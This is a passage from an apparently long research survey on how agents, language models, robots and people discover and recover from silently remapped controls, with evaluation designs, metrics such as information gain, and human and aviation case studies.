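The ledge and the robot are both cases of a more general problem in which the agent's situation includes its belief. Beside the ledge at p = 0.1, the agent should act, but on the same square at p = 0.5, it should test, so the square alone doesn't determine the best action. The Bayes-adaptive formulation therefore defines the state as the pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the belief. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for the value of such a pair:

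V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward of action a, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ discounts later rewards. After seeing s′, the agent updates its belief from b to b′ by Bayes' rule. In the ledge example, if reaching safety is worth 0, the agent's options are worth −10p for "left", −10(1 − p) for "right" and −2 for the test. The equation contains no special reward for learning, so a test has value only because it lets the agent choose better afterwards.

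This equation turns a problem with an unknown mapping into a planning problem with known rules, but it can rarely be solved exactly. An agent with four keys and four possible outcomes per press has 16 possible continuations at each step, so looking ten presses ahead means considering about a trillion histories. *Learning is planning* (2012) notes that the number of belief states grows exponentially with the length of history considered, even in a very small environment. With continuous controls, the difficulty appears after just two commands. Klenske and Hennig show that the best second command depends on the first in such a complicated way that the expected cost has no exact formula, so they had to estimate it by random sampling.

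A common shortcut is to draw a mapping at random from the current belief and act as if it were true until the next draw. This explores without planning, but the agent never takes an action just to test the mapping. Beside the ledge at p = 0.3, it would act on the wrong mapping 42% of the time and lose 4.2 on average, compared with 3 if it followed its best guess and 2 if it tested.

Another approach is to add a bonus to the reward for actions whose effects are uncertain. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) uses such bonuses for linear systems because they keep the calculation simple, and because near-optimal control alone may not provide enough data to find the optimal controller. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus. For example,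 a bonus for rarely pressed keys would reward the grid-world agent for testing "up" even if it knew that only "left" and "right" could have changed.

Guez and colleagues instead simulate the future many times. Each simulation draws one possible environment from the agent's belief and follows a sequence of actions in it. They average the outcomes to find the best first action, counting any later benefit from learning something early. The method converges on the exact solution as the number of simulations grows. In a standard maze problem, it earned an average total reward of 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier method.

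A remapping is easier than most such problems if the agent has a short list of possible mappings. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Won and colleagues, 2012) reduces harder problems to this form by sampling a finite set of hypotheses in advance, so that standard planning programs can solve them approximately. *VariBASed* (2026) approximates both the belief and the policy with neural networks and combines them with planning by random sampling. A linear system may not need an exact solution if its uncertainty is small. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a proof that certainty equivalence is nearly optimal in that case, and its method focuses tests on the parameters that matter most for control.

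### What makes a test safe

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that an agent can always return from wherever its actions take it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored enough. It therefore defines exploration as safe when the agent remains able to return. Limiting an agent to policies that guarantee this is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the paper gives a faster method that is always safe but may explore less than it could.

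After a remapping, returning is harder because the agent may not know which key will undo its last move. A test is safely reversible only if the agent can undo it under every mapping it considers possible. With four reshuffled movement keys, one solution is to press each key once. The four moves cancel out in any order, so the agent ends where it started whatever the mapping. It also stays within the three-by-three block of squares around its starting point, so the test is safe if that block is clear and the controls don't slip.

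Reading a file is normally harmless, but if a software agent's tool names may have been reassigned, a call to "read_file" could delete something. The agent can avoid this by testing its tools on a copy of the data.

With continuous controls, the agent can start with small commands. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) treats an untried option as safe if it is close enough to one known to be safe, and also requires a safe route there and back. Suppose a command of 0.1 leaves a robot arm 3 cm from an obstacle, and the clearance can shrink by at most 20 cm per unit of command. If the robot keeps a 1 cm margin for error, it can try commands up to 0.2. The result may justify a larger test.

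The agent may also have to learn which actions it can't undo. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes an earlier method that trains a second policy to bring the agent back to its starting state. If that policy is predicted to fail after an action, the action is probably irreversible. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent can ask a human to reset the environment and label which of the agent's recent states were reversible. The agent then learns to avoid actions that lead to irreversible states.

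Sometimes no test is safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents have bleak prospects if they explore very general environments where mistakes may be permanent. It proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually performs about as well as the mentor or better. The agent beside the ledge could also ask for help if it had no safe square to test on. At p = 0.5, asking would be worthwhile if the penalty for it were below 5.

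## How can an evaluator tell testing from persisting or flailing?

If the grid-world agent presses "up" after "left" has moved it the wrong way, it may be testing "up" or just pressing keys at random. An evaluator can often tell which by designing the task so that testing and random pressing lead to different sequences of presses, and by comparing the agent with simple programs that always persist, choose at random or test efficiently.

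### Designing the change

The agent first has to show that it knows the old mapping. Otherwise, a wrong press after the change may only mean that it never learned its controls. Psychologists check for this in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and works out the current rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect". The rule changes without warning after a run of correct answers. *Plasma Phospholipid Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Associations with Neurocognition* describes a version with a run of ten, and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave language models a version with a run of five. A player choosing randomly among the four piles would get five in a row right about once in 1,000 tries. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses the same design for causal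 learning. The agent confirms several times that two objects together switch on a detector, and then the rule changes without warning.

This first phase should cover every command that may change, because an agent that has only walked left hasn't shown that it knows what "up" does. In Toh and colleagues' experiment with reassigned tool names, Gemini 3.1 Pro had successfully called an average of only 20.75 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task. Some of its later searching was therefore an attempt to discover tools for the first time, not to recover from a change.

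The agent should not be able to detect the change until it acts. *GLOVE* (2026) calls this implicit drift, in contrast to explicit drift, which an agent can see in its interface. The evaluator must know exactly when the change happens, because scoring starts there. The first press after the change should not count against the agent, which had no reason to expect anything new. For the same reason, *Executive function predictors of science achievement in middle-school students* treats the second card after a rule change as a child's first chance to respond to the change.

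The task must also remain solvable, and one unlucky test should not ruin it. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) built mazes with doors, switches and decoys. They used exhaustive search to confirm that each maze had a solution, and checked that no single use of a decoy could make it unsolvable. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and Singh, 2026) checks before any agent runs that each change takes effect correctly and that the grader separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Without such checks, a fault in the experiment could look like a failure of the agent.

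### Control conditions

A control condition in which nothing changes shows how many errors and stray presses the agent makes anyway. This condition must match the main one in every other respect. The 15 models that Toh and colleagues tested completed an average of 93% of episodes when tools had ordinary names, 32% when the names were meaningless but stayed the same, and 23% when the names were meaningless and some were reassigned between tasks. Most of the fall from 93% to 23% therefore came from the loss of meaningful names rather than the reassignment.

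An evaluator can tell the agent about the change to see whether it could cope if it knew. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) gives command-line agents a short note on what is unusual about their environment, but not on how to deal with it. An agent that succeeds only with the note has trouble discovering the change. One that fails either way may be unable to adapt even when it knows what has changed.

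The announced condition also helps identify test actions. If the grid-world agent steps up and down before setting off just as often when the evaluator has told it the new mapping, those steps are probably a habit rather than tests.

In another condition, commands sometimes fail at random while the mapping stays the same. An agent that switches keys after every failure may look like a good tester after a remapping, but here it will abandon keys that work. In Toh and colleagues' version, a message identifies each timeout. Similarly, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game for language models in which a log records a failed move as a slip. A slip that moves the agent the wrong way without a message is a stricter control because the agent has to infer the cause.

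An evaluator needs enough runs in each condition. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one source of difficulty at a time but ran only five episodes per setting, so a single episode could change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

An evaluator can also measure detection separately from recovery. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), agents report when they notice that a rule has changed, and lose points for reporting too early. The drawback is that the agents know a change is coming.

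### Measures of persisting and recovery

Haznitrama and colleagues measure persisting as the rate at which an agent returns to a rule that feedback has already ruled out:

persisting rate = turns on which the agent uses a ruled-out rule / turns on which feedback has ruled out at least one rule

In the grid world, an agent might press "left" ten times to go left. The result of the first press contradicts its old mapping, and the agent persists on all nine presses that follow, so its rate is 100%. If the controls sometimes slip, the evaluator should start counting only once the evidence against the old mapping is strong. In the earlier example, where the controls slipped one time in 20, the evidence was strong after the third contrary outcome.

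The rate of stale calls is a better measure of persisting than the count, because an agent that gives up early has few chances to persist. Toh and colleagues found that some models made fewer stale calls in the study's hardest setting because they ended the session sooner.

Errors that do not follow an old rule may be flailing. An evaluator can sort them with the rule in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), which counts a first failed attempt as exploratory if it is informative and leads the agent to adapt, but counts as noise any further attempts in a direction the agent has already ruled out.

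To count wasted actions, the evaluator needs to know what a good recovery costs. Guruprasad and colleagues use exhaustive search to find d(s), the fewest actions that lead from state s to the goal, and define

progress = 1 − d(final state) / d(starting state)

Progress is 1 if the agent reaches the goal, and zero or less if it ends no closer than it began. However, the search uses full information about how the maze works, so it sets too strict a standard after a silent remapping. By that standard, the earlier agent that tested "right" straight after its first wrong move wasted two presses, although it had no reason to suspect a swap before that move. Only presses beyond the five that agent used should count as wasted.

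Toh and colleagues calculate a similar standard for tools. Each change in their experiment moves 7 of the 28 tool names around a closed chain. An agent that keeps calling the old name of whichever tool it has just found will reach the tool it needs in six extra calls. A task requires four tools, and there is a 71% chance that at least one of them has moved, so the expected number of extra calls is 4.25. They compare this with the number of actions an agent takes beyond the five the task requires.

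This comparison overstates how many actions the change adds if the agent is also inefficient without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 28.7 actions on each later task when names moved, 23.7 more than the minimum. But it used 9.8 when no names moved, so the change added only about 18.8. Toh and colleagues also measure how often an agent calls the next name in the chain within three actions, and compare that rate with choosing at random among the names it knows. An agent cannot do well on this measure just by making more calls.

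An agent that is testing should return to the task once it has worked out the mapping. In card sorting, Haznitrama and colleagues count a rule as acquired after three correct answers in a row, then measure the share of later answers that are wrong. In a grid world, the equivalent is the share of key presses that bring the agent no closer to its goal after it has seen what the relevant keys do. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) instead measures the reward that the best possible use of the gathered information would have earned. If a perfect planner could reach the goal using the agent's record of outcomes but the agent does not, the agent has tested enough but failed to use the results.

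Predictions can show what the agent has learned. Before the agent presses a key, the evaluator asks it how likely that key is to move it in each direction, and after the press asks again about all four keys. Suppose the agent knows that its keys are reshuffled and has seen the "left" key move it right. It should give the "up" key a one in three chance of moving it in each of the other three directions. After trying three different keys, it should also be able to predict the fourth without pressing it, which an agent that only remembers what each key did cannot do. The evaluator should ask these questions in a copy of the session, so that they don't prompt the agent to start testing.

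### Scoring four commands and 28 commands

Information gain combines several of these ideas into one score. In the earlier case of four reshuffled movement keys, with 24 equally likely mappings and no slips, an agent that presses "left" ten times learns what the key does from the first press and nothing from the other nine. Six mappings remain possible, so it has gained 2 bits, or 0.2 per press. An agent that presses three different keys narrows the mappings to one and gains all 4.58 bits, or 1.53 per press.

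A program that presses keys at random also finds the mapping quickly. Its first press is always new, its next new key takes 4/3 presses on average, and the one after that takes 4/2, for a total of 4.33. In its first three presses it gains an average of 3.86 bits, which is 84% of the maximum. The evaluator can place an agent on a scale between random choice and the best possible testing:

score = (agent's bits − random chooser's bits) / (best tester's bits − random chooser's bits)

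After three presses, the systematic tester scores 1, the random chooser averages 0 and the agent that keeps pressing "left" scores about −2.6. Persisting is therefore easy to recognise. Flailing is harder to tell from testing, because a random chooser's first three presses are all on different keys 37.5% of the time.

When 28 commands have been completely reshuffled, an agent that tests them systematically needs up to 27 calls to work out what each one does, while an agent that picks commands at random needs about 82 on average. After 27 calls, the random agent has typically tried only 17 or 18 different commands.

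| | 4 commands | 28 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic tester | 3 | 27 |
| Random chooser, on average | 4.33 | about 82 |
| Chance that the random chooser does as well as the tester | 37.5% | about 1 in 4 billion |

An evaluator can therefore barely tell flailing from testing when the agent has few actions to choose from. Repeating the experiment helps, since a random chooser's first three key presses would all be different after every one of five remappings only 0.7% of the time. But repeated changes also teach the agent to expect them. A larger action set avoids this problem, but the evaluator still can't distinguish an agent that tries every command in turn from one that uses earlier results to choose the next.

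The score should use the information an action was expected to provide, not the information it gave, because even a good test can leave an agent less certain. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that search for documents, where a misleading document can make the actual information gain negative. The evaluator should also count only information that the task requires.

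Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made comparisons of this kind in a chemistry simulation, where language models had five experiments to identify which of 20 reaction mechanisms was at work. One reference program spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions, a second learned from how much earlier experiments had reduced uncertainty, and a third used a simulator to estimate expected information gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the mechanism more often than the first two programs but less often than the third. Its experiments were also less evenly spread than the first program's, which is evidence that it was not only covering the space. Kuroki and colleagues caution that such patterns do not prove that any individual experiment was meant to distinguish between hypotheses.

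### Accidental tests and sensible retries

Moves towards the goal can reveal the mapping by accident. To separate these from deliberate tests, the evaluator can attach a penalty to testing and vary how much the agent gains from it. In the earlier ledge example, the penalty was 2 for a test and 10 for a fall, so an agent that thought a swap was 50% likely should have tested. If the penalty for a fall were only 2, the same agent should act without testing. An agent that takes the test action in the first case but not in the second is probably doing so for the information.

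Repeating an action can be right when outcomes are noisy, so the number of repeats alone doesn't show whether an agent repeats too much. In Karim and Keon's *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language models in a simulated laboratory had 60 measurements to find a good protein, and could use each one on a new candidate or one they had already tried. On an artificial dataset, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats, while the five models ranged from 14% to 94%. On two real protein datasets, the best scripted strategy hardly repeated anything, so even 14% was high by comparison.

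Three of the models still repeated at least half of their measurements when readings were exact, so noise was not the main reason for the repeats. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three, and Karim and Keon conclude that the models had run short of new candidates worth trying. An agent that seems to be persisting may also lack alternatives, and the evaluator can check this by listing the commands it hasn't tried.

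### Checking that the agent uses what it sees

An agent that ignores the scene cannot learn from a test, but it may still complete the task. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) examined models that choose driving actions from images. In the paper's simulator, a program that always chose "slow" travelled an average of 514 metres and crashed in 3% of episodes, while a scripted controller that knew where the other vehicles were travelled about 445 metres and crashed in 37.5%.

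De Curtò and colleagues therefore kept the prompt the same and replaced the image with a grey rectangle, random noise, a different frame or a mirrored copy. They also sent the original image a second time. One model, Kimi K3, changed its action 77% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but it also changed its action 79% of the time when it saw the same image again, so the first result doesn't show that it was using the image.

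Another model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, chose "slow" for 142 of 144 real images and "stop" for every grey or noisy one. It responded to whether there was a road but hardly at all to what was on it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did respond to distance, typically choosing "stop" when the vehicle ahead was near. But it never switched to "right" when de Curtò and colleagues mirrored the 50 images for which it had chosen "left". Reversing the left and right controls would reveal little about such an agent, because its choice of "left" does not depend on where anything is.

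An evaluator can check whether an agent uses the result of a test action by copying a session just after a press and changing only the outcome. In one copy the agent sees that it moved right, and in the other that it moved up. If its next presses are the same in both, it has ignored the result. Running each copy several times shows how much the agent's choices vary by chance.

### Prompts and written reasoning

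Instructions can encourage the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka warn agents in their prompt that the world may "change over time". In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), card sorters know that the rule could change but not when or how, and the instructions in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) state that it will. These experiments measure how agents respond to a change they have reason to expect, which may be easier than noticing an unexpected one.

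Warnings about repetition can also increase it. When de Curtò and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-72B that earlier controllers had failed by repeating the same action, the share of its most common action rose from 37% to 93%. Results from one prompt are therefore weak evidence about a model, and an evaluator who picks the prompt after seeing the scores can bias the result. Guruprasad and colleagues avoided this by comparing 12 set-ups on 15 separate mazes before their main evaluation. The choice mattered, since removing the text description of the current state reduced solved episodes from 27 to 5 out of 45.

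Whether an action is a test depends on the agent's reasons, which its written reasoning may not reliably show. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records when choosing experiments. But a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with rarer or more novel choices, and the models mostly stayed close to candidates already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of skill, not insincerity. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore also estimates beliefs from a model's internal activity.

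Better written reasoning does not necessarily lead to better tests. Kuroki and colleagues instructed nine models to update their beliefs, compare hypotheses, design an experiment to distinguish between them and predict its outcome. The average score for written predictions rose for all nine, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, with no clear improvement for any model. A written plan to test "up" is useful evidence of the agent's reasons, but the evaluator still has to work out whether pressing "up" could have distinguished between the remaining possible mappings.

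## What do people do when their controls are changed?

People usually learn changed controls quickly, but they keep making mistakes even after they have seen enough to avoid them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked 120 people to finish a platform game using the arrow keys. Another 120 played the same game with all four keys reversed, so that "left" moved the figure right and "down" made it jump. The second group took about 3 minutes on average to finish, compared with 1.8 minutes for the first, and died more often.

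Pressing "left" once and "up" once is enough to reveal this reversal and takes a second or two, so finding the new mapping probably accounts for little of the extra minute. A player who correctly believes that the keys are reversed may still press the old one when an enemy approaches, and Dubey and colleagues describe the knowledge they disrupted as muscle memory. Average times can't show how often players did this, because a player who was slow to notice the reversal would also have taken longer.

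Changes to what players saw slowed them much more. They took 4.3 minutes when plain blocks of colour replaced the objects and ladders, and 20 minutes when the game hid all the visual clues that Dubey and colleagues had studied. Dubey and colleagues then made a version that also reversed gravity and reassigned the keys at random, and found it extremely hard to complete themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. In the ordinary game, a player who sees the figure walk the wrong way can blame the keys at once, because everything else behaves as expected. There are many more possible explanations when gravity and the scenery are also strange.

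The habits that slow people down after a reversal help them the rest of the time. On a smaller game with ordinary controls, people needed about 3,000 key presses and other inputs, while a program that learned by trial and error, with an added reward for curiosity, needed about four million. Reversing the keys before training would make no difference to a program that starts with no information about what they do.

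### Finding out which figure one controls

A player may not know which figure on the screen the keys move. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, gave 124 people simple video games in which they had to work out which of several candidate figures was theirs before they could play effectively. The players were nearly optimal at this task, which the researchers call self-orienting.

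Suppose there are four identical figures on the screen. One obeys the player, and the other three are decoys that each move in a random direction at every step. If the player knows what the keys do, they can rule out any figure that moves the wrong way after a press. Each decoy has a one in four chance of moving the right way, so the chance that only the player's own figure remains is 42% after one press, 82% after two and 95% after three.

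If the keys have also been reshuffled, the first press rules out nothing, because any of the four directions could be the correct one. The best second press is the same key again. The player's own figure will repeat its movement, while each decoy has a one in four chance of doing so, so the player has a 42% chance of knowing for certain which figure is theirs after two presses. Pressing a different key would rule out only the decoys that moved in the same direction twice, and the chance of eliminating all three would be under 2%.

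De Freitas and colleagues also tested well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a neural network by trial and error to earn rewards. These algorithms excel at much more complex video games but were far from optimal at self-orienting. The task is hard for any policy that chooses each press from the current picture alone, because the player has to compare the pictures before and after a press. The policy also has to start testing again whenever the player is switched to a different figure, so memorising which figure was right last time doesn't help.

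*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* tested three OpenAI models on a similar problem, a grid world where they had to reach a goal without knowing which figure they controlled. GPT-4o was close to optimal. The ability was absent in o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it acts, but present in o3, another reasoning model. The paper attributes o3's success to more advanced training methods, such as backtracking. But o4-mini is smaller than o3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning or of any training method. All three models are now several generations old.

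People can also work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, as in AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 32 people who learned grid-world games whose objects were identified only by colour. The players solved 75% of the levels. A standard deep reinforcement-learning program solved 28% and needed far more experience than people did to get its first wins. DeepSeek V3.2, the best of eight language models that reason in writing, solved 65%. Most of the eight needed about as many moves as people did to win a level for the first time.

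After that first win, people became more efficient than the language models, needing a median of 32 moves for each further win on the same level, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models replayed their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one. The smaller Qwen models did this most, and the DeepSeek models hardly at all. These games tested whether players could discover rules, not whether they could recover from a remapping, so they are only indirect evidence about changed controls.

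### Learning what kind of change to expect

Someone who has dealt with one reversal may find the next one easier. *Structure Learning in a Sensorimotor Association Task* (Braun, Waldert and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 20 students. One square in a three-by-three grid lit up, and the student had to press the correct button in a matching grid of buttons. A high beep meant the press was correct, and a low tone meant it was wrong. The students first learned the normal mapping, in which each square matched the button in the same position. They then learned two shifts, in which the correct button was one place to the right or left, and two mirror images, one for each axis, followed by a random mapping.

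There are 362,880 ways to pair nine squares with nine buttons, or about 18.5 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. A first guess has a one in nine chance of being right, so the tone that follows it provides only about half a bit on average. A student who knew that the mapping was a shift to the left or to the right could identify it with one press, by trying the button that would be correct for a right shift. Distinguishing the two mirror images requires a square other than the centre one, because the centre button is correct for the centre square under both.

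The students learned the shifts and mirrors faster than the random mapping. They also learned the second shift faster than the first, whichever direction came first, and the second mirror faster than the first. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, with only ten students per group. Neither group alone improved reliably from one mirror to the next, and the improvement was significant only when Braun and colleagues combined the groups. Reversing the order within each pair rules out the possibility that one direction was simply easier, but general practice may still have helped, because the second mapping of each kind always came later.

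Braun and colleagues then asked what kind of learner would show the same pattern. They considered a simple neural network and a reinforcement-learning model, both of which stored links between squares and buttons. These models learned a shift no faster than a random mapping, and learning one shift did not help them learn the other. A Bayesian model with a single list of mappings could learn shifts faster if it gave them a high probability at the start. But in this model, evidence for a right shift is evidence against a left shift, so learning one doesn't make the other easier to learn.

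The model that matched both effects kept a second set of probabilities, for kinds of mapping. Suppose a learner gives a 10% probability to "some kind of shift", divided equally between right and left. Once it has learned a right shift, it may give an 80% probability to the next mapping also being a shift. The left shift then starts at 40% instead of 5%, although the learner has never seen one. People could narrow their hypothesis set this way before making any tests.

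The same expectation can slow a learner down when it is wrong. Just after a change, the students were more likely to repeat a button they had already found was wrong for a given square, and many of these repeated errors fitted the kind of mapping they had learned before. They also forgot correct answers. On the random mapping they needed about twice as many trials as an ideal learner, which would make neither mistake. The students were told whenever the mapping changed, so their early errors did not come from failing to notice the change.

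### Keeping the goal separate from the keys

Remapping the controls leaves the goal where it was, but a person benefits from this only if they store what they know about the goal separately from what they know about the controls. Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, examined this in three online experiments with 129, 114 and 115 people. Each person moved a circle around a six-by-six grid, using one of two mappings from keys to directions, and had to discover which of several labelled goals gave a reward. A colour marked each context, a combination of one mapping and one goal. After training, people saw new colours without being told that anything they had learned would still apply.

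In the first experiment, each mapping always came with the same goal during training. People then chose the correct goal more often in new contexts that kept these pairings than in contexts that switched them, so they had evidently used the keys as a clue to the goal. In the second experiment, some goals appeared with both mappings, and people favoured the goal that had been correct in the most contexts, whichever mapping applied. On their first attempt in a new context, they chose it 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the third experiment, keys and goals were less closely linked than in the first, and people showed some of both tendencies.

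Whether people can adapt to new keys and keep the same goal depends partly on what they have seen before. Someone who has always used the same keys to reach the same place may wonder whether the destination has changed along with the keys. If they then head for a different goal, an evaluator might mistake this for aimless behavior.

The experiments provide only weak evidence that people reuse the mappings themselves. If a person knows two mappings and a key from one fails to move the circle up, the obvious next step is to press the key for "up" in the other. Franklin and Frank looked for this behaviour and expected more of it in the second experiment, where keys and goals were nearly independent. The difference was in the expected direction, but its 95% interval included zero. People in the second experiment had also practised more, with 112 training trials compared with 32.

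### Automatic corrections that make errors worse

The button-pressing results suggest that people represent a mapping and reason about it, but evidence from reaching movements suggests that they don't do this for everything. When people miss a target they are reaching for, they correct the next movement partly without meaning to, which psychologists call implicit adaptation. They can also use an explicit strategy, which is a deliberate change of aim, such as pointing to the left of a target because the last attempt went too far to the right.

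Suppose a person who can't see their hand moves a cursor towards a target straight ahead, on a screen that reverses left and right. Their hand drifts 5 degrees to the right, so the cursor drifts 5 degrees to the left. If the automatic correction shifts each new movement by a fifth of the last visible error, in the opposite direction, the hand goes 6 degrees to the right, then 7.2, and the cursor ends up further from the target each time. Without the reversal, the same correction would reduce the error to 4 degrees and then 3.2.

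Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, found that implicit adaptation under mirror-reversed vision pushes movements the wrong way. This is hard to explain if the motor system learns to predict where each command will send the cursor and plans with those predictions, because a system that had correctly learned the reversal would move the hand in the opposite direction. The result is expected if errors change the policy directly, under a fixed assumption that the cursor goes where the hand goes. That assumption works in ordinary life and under many distortions, but it is false under mirror reversal.

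A poor model can also produce a wrong-way correction, so the correction alone doesn't show that people change their policy directly. If the person's motor system predicted the cursor at 5 degrees right but the cursor appeared at 5 degrees left, it might update its model as if everything had shifted 10 degrees to the left. It would then send the hand 10 degrees to the right, which makes the error worse. Hadjiosif and colleagues therefore also examined how the adaptation developed over time and differed between targets, and found that both fitted direct changes to the policy better than planning with an updated model.

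Someone who realises that the screen is mirrored can use an explicit strategy on the next attempt, aiming left to reach a target on the right. Meanwhile, the automatic process may continue to correct in the wrong direction. To measure the automatic process separately, researchers can ask people to stop using any strategy and aim straight at the target, then see how far their movements still deviate.

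A person may therefore have an accurate model of the new mapping but a policy that doesn't use it. This could also explain some of the mistakes with reversed arrow keys, though the parallel is loose because an arrow key has no angle to adjust. Those players may have been fighting a habit of choosing certain keys, which is a different process from gradually correcting a reach.

### Reversed ailerons in flight

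The crew of Air Astana flight 1388 had to cope with reversed aileron controls when a bad test could have killed them. In November 2018, three pilots and three technicians took off from Portugal in an Embraer 190 with misconnected aileron cables. The Portuguese accident investigation authority's *Final Report E190 manoeuvring NE of Lisbon Portugal, 11 Nov 2018* (GPIAAF, 2020) attributes the loss of control primarily to the incorrect cable installation. The aircraft became extremely difficult to control as it entered cloud, where the pilots could not see the horizon, and no flight control warning appeared.

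According to flight data reported by FlightGlobal, the aircraft rolled more than 90 degrees to the left while the pilot held the yoke, or control wheel, hard to the right. Holding the yoke to the right would stop a left roll with normal ailerons but makes it worse with reversed ones.

The crew switched the flight controls to Direct Law, a back-up mode in which computers modify the pilots' commands less, and regained partial control. They also used the yoke as little as possible to roll the aircraft. Once they could see outside, they flew to Beja, in southern Portugal, and landed on their third approach, according to Flight Safety Australia.

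The crew understood that the ailerons were behaving erratically, according to ans.kz, which cites the Kazakh aviation authorities. Pilots who think the ailerons are unpredictable should use them as little as they can, as this crew did, while pilots who think they are reversed should turn the yoke the other way. Like the cautious controller that sends small commands when it doesn't know which way they work, the crew limited the damage from a wrong input but got less evidence about how the yoke moved the ailerons. A large deliberate test would have given them more evidence but could have rolled the aircraft over again.

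The fault was also hard for the crew to identify because they were operating in closed loop, with each input a reaction to the aircraft's last movement. Maintenance staff had failed to identify it on the ground too. After a caution message indicated that part of the flight control system had failed, they spent 11 days troubleshooting, with support from the manufacturer, without noticing the reversed cables. They could have tested for the fault by turning the yoke to the right and checking whether the right aileron went up. This test takes little effort on the ground, but someone has to watch the aileron and know which way it should move.

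## Can trained policies and robots recover a changed mapping?

Trained policies and robots can often recover when their controls change, but few run separate tests to do so. Most learn from the outcomes of ordinary movements towards the goal. Some can do this because they were trained to work out what each command does. Others rely on a second program that infers the new mapping and corrects the policy's commands.

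### Learning what each command does

Zeng and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated robot that has to work out anew in each episode what its movement commands do. The robot has 16 commands: three forward movements, 12 rotations and one that ends the episode. After each movement, a part of the policy called the action-impact encoder compares the camera images from before and after and updates a summary of what that command does. The policy chooses its next command from these summaries, so it can't memorise what a command did during training.

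The changes in training were small, at most 5 cm for forward movements and 15° for rotations. In the tests they were as large as 40 cm and 180°. The rotation commands are spaced 30° apart around the full circle, so adding 90° to each one permutes them, so that "rotate 30°" does what "rotate 120°" did before. The policy's success rate hardly varied with the size of the change, except when the forward changes were largest, while those of four other methods fell sharply.

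This policy can decide to try a new command but not which one, because all untried commands have the same summary and it is equally likely to pick any of them. An agent that knew all rotations had changed by the same amount could work out all 12 from a single press. This policy has to try a rotation before it can distinguish that rotation from the other untried ones.

The policy also repeats commands that don't work. When Zeng and colleagues disabled the five clockwise rotations, it still reached its target in 98% of episodes by turning the other way, compared with 29% for the best alternative. A systematic tester would press each disabled command once, making five presses in total. This policy pressed them about 16 times per episode, and it repeated at least one of them in 82% of episodes. The alternatives pressed them at least 85 times per episode.

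In a small trial on a real robot, with changes of up to 10 cm and 60° added in software, the policy found its target in 13 of 20 attempts. A standard policy trained with the same small changes found it in six.

### Training on many mappings

Other policies choose each action using a record of their earlier moves and the outcomes, while the neural network stays the same. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

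Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the best action from the agent's position and a record of moves in the same environment. In one experiment with this Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the goal was always in the same corner of a 10-by-10 grid, but the effects of the five commands (four directions and "stay") were shuffled. The researchers kept 20 of the 120 possible arrangements out of training. Given a record of 100 moves, the model acted optimally under all 20.

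The model didn't choose those moves. In the standard version of the task, the records came from a program that picked commands at random. If that was also true here, each command appeared about 20 times, far more evidence than the model needed.

The model also did well when it started with no record and chose its own actions, becoming nearly optimal after one episode. However, it adds moves to its record only when an episode ends, so it can't respond to a surprise during the first one. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a slightly modified version behaves exactly like posterior sampling, the shortcut described earlier that never takes an action just to test the mapping.

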